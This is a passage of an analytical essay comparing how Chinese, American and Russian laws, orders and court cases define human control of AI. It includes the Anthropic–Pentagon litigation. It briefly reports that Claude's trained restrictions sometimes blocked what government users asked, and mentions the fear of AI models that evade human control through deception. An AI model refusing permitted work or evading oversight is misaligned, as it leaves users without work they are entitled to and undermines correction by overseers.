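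Wen's commentary goes further than the government documents. It begins with the *Book of Changes*, which distinguishes the Way from the implement (*qi*), and argues that implements are useful only when the Way governs them. The same character, *qi*, appears in Confucius's remark that a gentleman is not a vessel, meaning that a cultivated person should not be limited to one use. So software is suited to being an implement, but a person is not suited to being a component of a system. This is close to Kant's distinction between persons and things, although Wen bases it on the cultivation of character and never derives a right from it.

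The classical material is a weak explanation of policy. Scholars and commentators choose passages that suit their arguments from a tradition that also contains less convenient ones. Wen cites the cook in the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, who carves an ox so skillfully that he no longer needs to look. In the same book, an old gardener refuses to use a simple device for drawing water because he believes that people who rely on machines acquire the hearts of machines. A government that wants AI in every industry could hardly cite the gardener as an authority. The classics may help to persuade Chinese readers, but Marxism and Party doctrine better explain what officials wrote.

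The image of AI as a tool does have an official audience in China. People's Daily (2026) interviewed the scholar Zhu Konglin about Xi's question of how people should get along with thinking machines. Zhu answered that AI must always serve people and never dominate them, and called this a red line. Neither Zhu nor Wen discussed what should happen when officials use the tool.

### Does human control mean Party control?

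Critics of Chinese AI policy think the answer is plain. According to *Geopolitics* (2025), an article in *Frontiers in Political Science*, China develops AI within a model of centralized control, ideological alignment and social stability that ranks collective order above individual rights. The article draws its evidence mainly from two industrial plans, *Made in China 2025* and the 2017 AI development plan, neither of which is chiefly about human oversight. It also defines authoritarian ideology as centralized control and collective order, so its reading of the plans partly follows from its definitions.

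The stronger evidence is in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses such services to uphold the core socialist values. These twelve values, which the Party announced in 2012, include democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law alongside patriotism and harmony. The same clause forbids content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, or that damages the nation's image. It also bans terrorist content, ethnic hatred, obscenity and harmful falsehoods.

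Regulators kept this political clause even as they relaxed their demands for technical reliability, which matters a good deal for human control. This shows how much they cared about the clause. Their draft of April 2023 would have required providers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data, but the final version asked only for effective measures to improve its quality. The final version also exempted systems that companies do not offer to the public, and added the principle that the state gives equal weight to development and security.

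China's cybersecurity standards committee also made compliance with the core socialist values testable. In a technical document published in February 2024, it told AI providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to check that at least 90 percent of sampled answers were acceptable. The first category of risk was content that violates those values. Models had to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions they should not answer. They could not pass by refusing everything, because they could refuse at most 5 percent of another set, which covered subjects such as China's political system, history and culture.

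If a chatbot accurately describes how the army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, its provider has broken Chinese rules. The system is still under control in the engineering sense, since its developer can correct it or shut it down, and it gave the user the answer she wanted. "Control" in this case means that the authorities decide what the machine may tell a citizen. Arcesati makes a similar point about the official vocabulary in DigiChina's forum, where she warns that *kekong* ("controllable") may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

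On political speech, then, the critics are right, and they are right about the part of the rules that regulators defended most firmly.

### The case for collective safety

The rest is not necessarily a pretext. The *Interim Measures* also require providers to prevent discrimination, respect privacy and reputation, keep minors from becoming dependent on their services, and set up a channel for complaints. The CAC reported in June 2025 that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI. Its targets included apps that undress people in photographs and tools that clone a face or voice without permission, which can be used to defraud people whatever they think of the Party.

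People in China can sometimes enforce their own legal protections against companies. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ordered companies to pay 250,000 yuan to a voice actor whose recordings were used to create an AI voice. The court treated a recognizable voice as part of her personality rights under the Civil Code, and European lawyers would largely accept that reasoning. Chinese rules on algorithms and AI agents also protect people from companies in certain ways.

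It is harder to judge whether officials worry about AI escaping everyone's control. Government-backed AI safety frameworks treat this as a risk, and Xi now does so publicly. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to the forum, sees a subtle shift, which she links to Chinese models getting closer to the frontier. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models. Arcesati doubts that the leadership shares foreign researchers' worries about misaligned AI, but reads Wen's commentary as a sign that the Party may want human control to include people's own judgment.

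China has no general AI statute yet. According to *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an article in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, the government has said it will strengthen research on AI legislation and move to drafting. The article warns against adopting strict rules for everything early on out of anxiety about risk, including the fear that AI will come to dominate people. Chinese scholars, like European ones, evidently disagree about how much safety regulation is needed.

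The protections listed so far restrain companies and private users. A harder case is when the danger comes from officials, as it did in June 2022 with software simpler than AI. During the pandemic, Chinese cities gave residents a colored health code on their phones, and people with a red code could not travel or enter public places. Customers of several rural banks in Henan province, who could not withdraw their savings, found that their codes turned red when they tried to go to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest. The city's Party discipline commission announced that officials had ordered red codes for 1,317 depositors without authority, and it punished five of the officials.

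People were in charge throughout. The officials had the power that human oversight is supposed to provide, to overrule an automated system, and they used it against the people the system was meant to protect. Other people corrected the abuse after a public outcry. So the state does not always back its officials, and the Party took the health code's collective purpose seriously enough to punish those who misused it. But the remedy came through Party discipline, at the commission's discretion. The depositors could not have sued under the 2021 norms' prohibition on improper use of power.

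### An organization of states

China has built its vocabulary into a new international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, the day before Xi's speech. Feng and Tang (2026), summarizing the agreement for Xinhua in *成立世界人工智能合作组织协定签署仪式在上海举行*, write that the organization adheres to the principle of *yiren weiben*. The English summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), uses the phrase "the people-centered principle" and lists the aims as cooperation, global governance and the safe, fair and orderly development of AI.

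Neither summary mentions a duty for members to keep any system under human control. China's legislature has approved the agreement, making China the first country to ratify it, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026), a report on a Foreign Ministry briefing in November. Ratification binds China to the organization, but judging by the published aims, the principle of serving people remains at step one of the commitment scale.

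In diplomacy, "people-centered" has come to mean mainly that poorer countries should get a share of AI. In June, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning paired the phrase with openness and inclusiveness and said that AI should not belong to major countries (Xinhua, *AI not owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest*, 2026). The 2023 Initiative asks companies and governments that supply AI abroad to respect the sovereignty and laws of the receiving country, and opposes the use of AI to interfere in its social system. These principles protect a small state from a powerful supplier, and also protect a government from outsiders who think it treats its citizens badly.

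Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, uses Taiwan to question the Initiative's promise to respect other cultures. Taiwan is building a language model on its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters to rely less on Chinese models, and Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project. The objection is a good one, since China does not recognize Taiwan as a state and the Initiative protects only states.

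Membership does not follow ideology closely. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, but also Brazil and Serbia, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Indonesia, an electoral democracy like Brazil, also signed. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years and promised cooperation centers for regional blocs in Africa, Latin America, Southeast Asia and the Arab world. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks China is betting that the offer will attract countries that cannot afford the best American models and are tired of following rules they did not write. In July, Schaefer was waiting for a broader range of countries to join before concluding that the effort had real traction. By November, the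 number of founding members had risen from 29 to 38.

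## Why do American documents disagree with one another about human oversight?

American documents disagree about human oversight mainly because their writers chose different ideas about authority from the same political tradition, which Bradford calls market-driven. These old ideas put different people in charge: the citizen who faces a decision, the owner of a business, the official whom voters elected, or the nation as a whole. Neither the Constitution nor that tradition changed between October 2022 and September 2026, but in that time the White House told Americans that they should be able to ask for a person in place of a machine, ordered companies to report on their most powerful AI models, canceled that order, and then asked the same companies for voluntary promises.

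### The citizen who asks for a person

In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science, published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The last of its five principles is that people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favor of a person, "where appropriate", and quickly reach someone who can fix the problem when a system fails or they want to contest its result. The *Blueprint* also calls for a human to consider any decision that goes against someone in sensitive areas such as criminal justice, employment, education and health.

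Under this principle, the woman who wants a loan could ask for a loan officer at the start, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR entitles her to one only when software alone makes the decision. But she could not enforce the principle in court. The Blueprint states in a legal notice at the front that it is non-binding and is not government policy, and that its principles might not suit some work in law enforcement and national security. The Blueprint sits at step two of the commitment scale.

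The reasoning behind it also differs from Europe's. In the European argument, being judged by a machine is wrong in itself, while an American lawyer would more likely object that nobody heard the person's side. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid government to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court held that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stopped their payments. The Blueprint's examples are often of this kind. In one, fraud-detection software wrongly flagged claims for unemployment benefits, and people had wages withheld and tax refunds seized without any chance to explain themselves to a person.

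Due process restrains the government but not private banks. To cover companies, the drafters had to draw on civil rights and consumer law, which offer less protection. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 entitles a refused applicant to the bank's main reasons, but not to have a person reconsider the decision.

In October 2023, President Biden turned part of the Blueprint into an instruction with Executive Order 14110. He told the White House budget office to write rules for federal agencies that included human consideration and remedies for people harmed by AI-assisted decisions. That moved the citizen's claim to step three, though only against the federal government.

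The same order gave federal officials a new responsibility to monitor AI companies and their models on the public's behalf. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defense, to make companies report when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any publicly known model had then used. Companies also had to share the results of their safety tests. The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control or oversight through deception. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office.

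### The company that builds the system

Trump revoked Biden's Order 14110 on his first day back in office and signed Executive Order 14179 on January 23, 2025. The new order credits American leadership in AI to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit, and makes it national policy to keep America's "global AI dominance". It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend or rescind whatever stood in the way of that policy. It does not mention human oversight, and it treats the threats to good AI as regulators, and developers who build in "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

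Distrust of regulation predates Trump. In 1997 the Clinton administration's framework for electronic commerce called for the private sector to lead and for governments to avoid undue restrictions. Supporters of this approach argue that companies lose customers if they treat them badly, that regulators can write bad rules and keep their jobs, and that officials cannot know in advance which uses of a new technology will prove valuable. On this view, a loan applicant who is treated badly can go to another bank. That offers her little protection if every bank buys its scores from the same supplier, or if she never learns why the first one refused her.

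The second Trump administration dropped federal oversight of AI companies far more completely than oversight of the government's own use of AI. In December 2020, Trump had ordered civilian agencies to clearly define human roles in their use of AI and to keep ways of disengaging systems that did not perform as intended. The budget office's April 2025 replacement rules still require human oversight and a way to appeal for the government's most consequential uses of AI.

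### Elected officials and foreign authorities

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, better known as the AI Action Plan. One of its three signatories was Michael Kratsios, who by then ran the office that had published the Blueprint. The plan describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" and proposes steering federal money away from states with AI laws it considers burdensome. In December another order told the attorney general to challenge such laws in court. The plan also acknowledges that nobody understands the inner workings of advanced models well, and it recommends a research program on interpretability and control led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It treats control of AI as an engineering problem for the government to fund and does not propose that anyone have a right to that control.

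America's AI Action Plan focuses mainly on the nation. It calls for allies to adopt American hardware, models and standards, and it accuses international bodies of promoting vague codes of conduct and giving way to Chinese influence. Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. American resistance to international authority has a long history, from the Senate's refusal to join the League of Nations to the decision to stay out of the International Criminal Court. Its defenders argue that only officials whom Americans elect may bind Americans. Biden's officials shared the aim of American leadership but pursued it through international texts, including the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which they sponsored in March 2024.

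On the day of the Action Plan, Trump also signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that lets agencies buy only language models that are truth-seeking and act as "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the Founding Fathers, when it drew them. The president is claiming control over what models tell officials, as a buyer who answers to voters.

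Chinese regulators also hold developers responsible for the political content of a model's answers. The American order is much narrower, since it applies only to what the government buys, and Trump wrote that officials should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. But the officials who sign the contracts decide what counts as neutral, so the order gives whoever holds office some power over the ideology of the models the government buys.

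### The White House texts of 2026

In June 2026 Trump moved part of the way back toward Biden's approach. His order of June 2 asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) presents this as a clear change of position. The order is mainly about cybersecurity (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The review is voluntary, and officials have no power to approve or block a launch, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026). Biden's order did not give them that power either, but it did impose reporting requirements on companies.

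On September 29, Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in all official communications (Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, 2026), and the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability. Two months after Xi called AI a trusted tool, the American government adopted a name that suggests a superior, though the only duty that comes with the name is to use it.

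The same day, leaders of the big AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (The News International, 2026) describes it as a voluntary safety pact. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

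| Text | Who should keep control | Against whom or what | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, October 2022 | The citizen | Institutions that leave decisions to software | 2 |
| Order 14110, October 2023 | Federal officials, for the public | AI developers, and models that evade control | 3, and 4 intended for companies |
| Order 14179, January 2025 | American companies | Regulators and "social agendas" | 3 |
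| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The nation and its companies | China, international bodies, strict states | 2 |
| Order on "woke AI", July 2025 | The president, as a buyer | Developers who build in political views | 3 |
| Order on frontier models, June 2026 | Companies, after officials have looked | Dangerous cyber capabilities | 3 for agencies, 2 for companies |
| Accord, September 2026 | Companies, in partnership with the White House | Regulation | 1 |

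The reversal of January 2025 is hard to explain by national interest. America's arsenal, its AI industry and its rivalry with China were the same on January 23 as they had been a week earlier, and only the governing party had changed. Ideas therefore mattered, but they were the ideas of a party and its president, and a single American model cannot account for a switch of that size. The order of June 2026 looks more like a response to circumstances, because the same president moved toward oversight without any change of ideology. In April, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had briefed senior officials on Mythos, a new model it was releasing for defensive cybersecurity. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the abilities of such models changed minds.

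### The Pentagon and Anthropic

By then, Anthropic and the Pentagon were already in court over who may set limits on military AI. The basic facts are mostly undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits through the software or see how the military used the model.

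In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth required such a clause in all of the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, the statute behind Biden's reporting duty, to make it supply Claude without limits. Hegseth was thus treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and indispensable.

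Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He signed the formal determination on March 3.

### The administration's case

The administration bases its argument on elections. Voters choose the president, the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and Congress writes the laws that limit soldiers and spies. In its view, a supplier that adds further limits transfers decisions from elected officials to people whom voters cannot remove. Trump wrote that the decision about how to fight wars "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF". Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of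 the United States military" and insisted that the president and the American people would settle the matter, "not unelected tech executives".

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, had a more practical complaint. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. That would make a company executive the gate, in Baum and Laux's sense, in the middle of a military operation. Michael also feared that a hostile supplier might disable or alter the model during fighting.

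Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, puts the case more mildly. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty commanders face when a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

This theory of human control is strong on the conduct of war, because few people would want a software company deciding during a battle which operations may go ahead. It is weaker on surveillance, because officials conduct surveillance in secret and voters can't hold them to account for what voters don't know about. It also depends heavily on the word "lawful". No statute required a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but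 a secretary can rewrite it. Within the statutes and the law of war, "all lawful uses" would therefore have covered whatever the department later decided to allow itself.

### The critics' case

Amodei agreed that the government, not a private company, makes military decisions. He objected to autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet do it reliably and a mistake would have serious consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. So the humans he wanted to keep in charge were the soldier who decides whether to attack and, indirectly, the American whom officials might otherwise watch. A more reliable model would remove his reason for keeping the soldier in charge, but someone who thinks that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity would still object to autonomous warfare.

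The administration was right to press another weakness in Anthropic's position. Nobody elected Amodei, and a company's limits protect people only while its managers keep them and only when its own product is used. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

Most of the government's critics do not claim that the Pentagon had to keep buying Claude. Rita Lin, the federal judge in California, agreed that the department could choose any supplier. But on August 27 she ruled that the government had punished Anthropic illegally by retaliating against it for its speech, denying it a chance to respond before the penalty, and misusing a statute that concerns sabotage by an adversary. Her ruling applied due process, the idea behind the Blueprint's human alternative, to protect a company from the executive.

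The evidence in her ruling damages the government's case. The official justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. Anthropic showed that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government's lawyers backed away from the claim of a hidden back door and cited a lack of trust instead. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

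Some defenders of free enterprise sided with Anthropic. The company's outside supporters listed in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) include the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation and the Foundation for American Innovation, along with retired officers, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Thayer is the only outside supporter listed for the government. The alliance behind Anthropic fits awkwardly with Bradford's market-driven model, under which a company and its customer would settle such terms themselves. Here the customer was the state, and when bargaining failed, it used powers that no other customer has.

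### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two places. The law in the California case defines a supply-chain risk by what "an adversary" might do to a system, while the law in the Washington case refers to "any person," which makes it easier to apply to an American company.

The Washington judges were more deferential from the start. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains vital technology during an armed conflict. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

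On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, found ample support for the view that Claude was a risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a current operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

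Lin had read both episodes differently. The refusals she discussed came from the ordinary commercial model, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The dispute about the operation came down to a remark an Anthropic executive made to a software supplier, and Amodei had told the department before the ban that the company had no objection.

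The courts also disagreed about motive. Katsas, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), points out that the department had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for two years, awarded it a contract, and acted only when negotiations broke down. That is a good reason to doubt that speech alone caused the ban, but it does not explain why refusing a contract term makes a company a likely saboteur. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she found that the statute did not authorize the action. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to other kinds of threat.

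Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal in the California case was also pending in October (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*). Even if Anthropic wins both cases, the Pentagon may decline to buy Claude and choose a supplier that allows every lawful use.

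## How does Russia connect human control of AI with sovereignty and traditional values?

Russian officials, like the Pentagon, distrust suppliers, but they do so because they fear that a foreign company's model will change what Russians believe. When they talk about keeping AI under control, they usually mean that Russians own the model, run it in Russia and have checked it against Russian values.

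At a Moscow AI conference in November 2023, President Vladimir Putin complained that Western search engines and generative models often ignore Russian culture, and he called a foreign monopoly of such systems in Russia unacceptable. At the same conference in 2025, he added that generative models can shape the values and outlook of whole countries. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin has claimed that ChatGPT and GigaChat, a model from the state-controlled bank Sberbank, have "a different understanding of good and evil", as quoted in Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values”* (2026).

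The reasoning runs like this:

1. A generative model picks up values from the texts it learns from and from the developers who correct its answers.
2. People increasingly learn about the world through such models.
3. So whoever builds a model has some influence over what its users believe.
4. Foreign builders have foreign values, and may answer to a hostile government.
5. Russians therefore need models that Russians build and govern.

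There is good evidence for the first step. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl and colleagues (2024) prompted many models to describe several thousand political figures, and found that Western and non-Western models gave different assessments of people involved in geopolitical conflicts. The same model's assessment of a person could also differ between Chinese and English, so the builder is not the only source of a model's values.

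The last step is much weaker, because it treats "Russians" as one person. A user in Moscow has no more say over GigaChat's answers than over ChatGPT's. If she opposes the war in Ukraine, a model that Russian officials have approved may serve her worse than a foreign one. The argument shows at most that somebody in Russia should control the model, and leaves open whether that should be the user, the company or the government.

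### Values and sovereignty before AI

Article 13 of Russia's 1993 constitution forbids the state to establish an official or compulsory ideology, and officials speak of values instead. Anna Varfolomeeva's Small Wars Journal article traces the policy to the winter of 2011, when tens of thousands of people in Moscow protested against election fraud. In her account, Putin concluded that Western values had become a means of destabilizing his government. The 2014 Military Doctrine then listed information activity that undermines Russia's spiritual and patriotic traditions as a military danger, and the 2021 National Security Strategy described the Westernization of culture as a threat to the country's "cultural sovereignty".

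In November 2022 Putin signed Decree 809, which defines the traditional values. The list begins with life, dignity, and human rights and freedoms, and also includes patriotism, service to the fatherland, the strong family, the priority of the spiritual over the material, collectivism and historical memory. The decree identifies the United States and other unfriendly states, transnational corporations, and some media and non-profit groups as sources of threat. A European lawyer could accept the first few values, but the decree has no rule for cases where dignity and patriotism conflict, so the official applying the list has to decide.

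Varfolomeeva argues that the AI restrictions and the values campaign belong to a single military doctrine, citing articles by Russian officers in the Defense Ministry's journal, *Military Thought*. The articles treat the formation of values as a battlefield, but they are weaker evidence about the AI law, which a civilian ministry drafted and which deals at length with copyright and data centers. Varfolomeeva herself leaves open whether anyone coordinates the policies centrally.

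Orthodoxy enters the official reasoning mainly through the decree, which credits several religions with shaping traditional values and gives Orthodoxy a special role. In their 2008 teaching on dignity, freedom and rights, the church's bishops held that God gives every human being worth, but that people preserve and increase their dignity by living morally, and that rights may not be set above spiritual values or love of one's country. In Kant's account, by contrast, dignity does not grow with good conduct. Officials have mostly used religion to describe the nation's heritage, though they could have based a theory of human oversight on the church's teaching, for instance by arguing that a machine cannot make moral choices because it has no conscience.

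The other strand is technological sovereignty. It was already a principle of Putin's first national AI strategy, approved by decree in October 2019. There it meant that Russia should be sufficiently self-reliant in AI, partly by preferring domestic technology. The government's 2023 concept of technological development defined it as having critical technologies in the country "under national control", and legislators made it the aim of a law on technology policy in December 2024. By then, Western sanctions had made technological sovereignty more urgent. Russia is short of computing power and advanced chips, as GIGA notes, and OpenAI has not officially offered ChatGPT there.

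### The law of July 2026

In March 2026 Russia's digital ministry published a general AI bill that would have applied to developers, operators, service owners and users. Its seven principles included the supremacy of human rights, respect for a person's autonomy and free will, technological independence and traditional values. The bill would also have allowed the state to ban or restrict AI that operates across borders.

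The presidential council on civil legislation objected that parts of the bill contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government sent a shorter version to the Duma, the lower house of parliament, on June 25, and deputies passed it in three readings on July 7 and 8. Putin signed it as Federal Law No. 243-FZ on July 26. The law applies only to large foundation models, which are general-purpose programs with at least a billion parameters.

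Two kinds of domestic model, sovereign and national, get a special status. A Russian company must develop a sovereign model at every stage and be able to reproduce the whole process, including training. A national model may contain foreign parts if they carry an open-source license. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains that, for either status, Russian public bodies or Russian citizens without a second nationality must control more than half the votes in the company. The model must also run in Russian-owned data centers in Russia when it answers users, and pass a check that it complies with Russian law and traditional values.

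The government may then decide where only these models are allowed. In finance, it needs the Bank of Russia's agreement, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026). Systems already in use have until September 2032 to switch if they keep their data in Russia. Foreign models remain legal elsewhere, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn companies that sending personal data to them may break other laws (*Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, 2026).

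Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the government wanted to give Russian AI "its own color", according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). It is still unclear what this means. The rules on status start in March 2027, and in October a presidential official, Tatyana Matveeva, told a forum that the by-laws on values were still being drafted, the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported. Chinese regulators published the size of their test and the pass mark, but nobody outside the Russian government can yet tell whether a model would fail for criticizing the war, insulting a religion or ignoring human rights, which are also on the list. The law sets no penalties of its own.

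The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad* (2026) describes the law as putting domestic models under state control. That description fits content and markets better than ownership, because a private Russian owner qualifies, but the government decides how to test a model and which customers must buy it. In February Putin had also created a presidential commission on AI, so both the rules and the policy behind them come from the executive.

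### What the texts promise about a human's final decision

The 2019 strategy did not list human control among its principles, but a government concept of August 2020 did. The concept, which instructed ministries how to develop AI rules until 2024, called for systems to be controllable by humans as far as their required degree of autonomy allows. This qualification weakens the requirement considerably, because the more autonomous a designer wants a system to be, the less human control the concept requires.

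The Code of Ethics of October 2021, written by a group of Russian technology companies and government bodies, sets a more demanding standard. It calls human beings and their rights the highest value and asks developers and operators of civilian AI to provide for human supervision. It says people should be able to cancel a system's socially or legally significant decisions where reasonable. Developers and operators should not hand "responsible moral choice" to a machine, and a person or organization must always answer for the results. Companies join voluntarily. Almost all of this would fit in the guidelines of the EU's expert group, except for an appeal to preserve the traditions of nations and peoples.

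Putin adopted much of this language when he revised the national strategy by decree in February 2024. The revised text rules out delegating responsible moral choices to AI, including decisions that could affect people's life or health. The decree directs officials, but it gives a patient or an accused person no grounds to sue.

The March 2026 bill would have gone further by letting people affected by an autonomous decision ask for an explanation and a review with human participation. In cases the government chose, organizations would also have had to offer a service without AI, according to the law firm BGP (2026). These rights seem to have disappeared with the rest of the broader bill. The detailed summaries of the final law by Pepeliaev Group and Denuo don't list them, and the jurist Elena Butaeva (2026) points out that the law no longer mentions users. Human primacy remains only in the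 definition of a large model, which may match or exceed the results of human thought but pursues goals that a human has set.

Russians have one older protection, Article 16 of the 2006 personal data law. It prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal consequences for a person, unless the person consents in writing or a federal law permits them. The article closely resembles a rule in the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. BGP's lawyers thought the March bill offered weaker protection because it required only notice and a right to appeal, so Russians may have been better protected without the bill.

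If a bank in Kazan used software alone to refuse a woman a loan, she could therefore rely on Article 16. The new law would probably not help her, because ordinary credit-scoring programs have far fewer than a billion parameters. Even if the bank used a large model and the government required it to be Russian, the new law would not require a person to read her application.

| Promise | Where it applies | Step |
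|---|---|---|
| Control as far as the required autonomy allows, 2020 concept | Ministries preparing rules, until 2024 | 3 |
| People can cancel significant decisions, 2021 code | Civilian AI of companies that joined | 2 |
| No moral choices delegated to AI, 2024 strategy | Officials carrying out AI policy | 3 |
| Human review on request, March 2026 bill | Autonomous decisions about citizens | None, abandoned |
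| No solely automated decisions without consent or a statute, 2006 law | Decisions with legal effects on a person | 4 |
| Russian ownership and a values check, 2026 law | Models seeking sovereign or national status | 4 from March 2027 |

These promises are weakest where the state itself uses AI. The March bill exempted defense, state security and policing. The final law instead allows federal laws and presidential acts to set special rules for those fields and for public administration, according to the city news agency Moskva. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Russia’s AI Integration in Criminal Justice* (2026) found AI at nearly every stage of criminal justice by July 2026, from predictive policing and facial recognition to the management of prosecutors' cases, but no finished professional guidelines for judges, prosecutors or police. Sergey Boyarsky, who chairs the Duma's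 information policy committee, described AI in December 2025 as first and foremost a military technology, in TASS's *AI is a military technology, not a toy* (2025). Much of what outsiders know about officials' reasoning comes from state outlets such as TASS or from the Kremlin. These sources are good evidence of the government's public message, but readers cannot tell from them whether anyone in a Russian ministry or police force actually overrules an AI system.

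### Great-power identity

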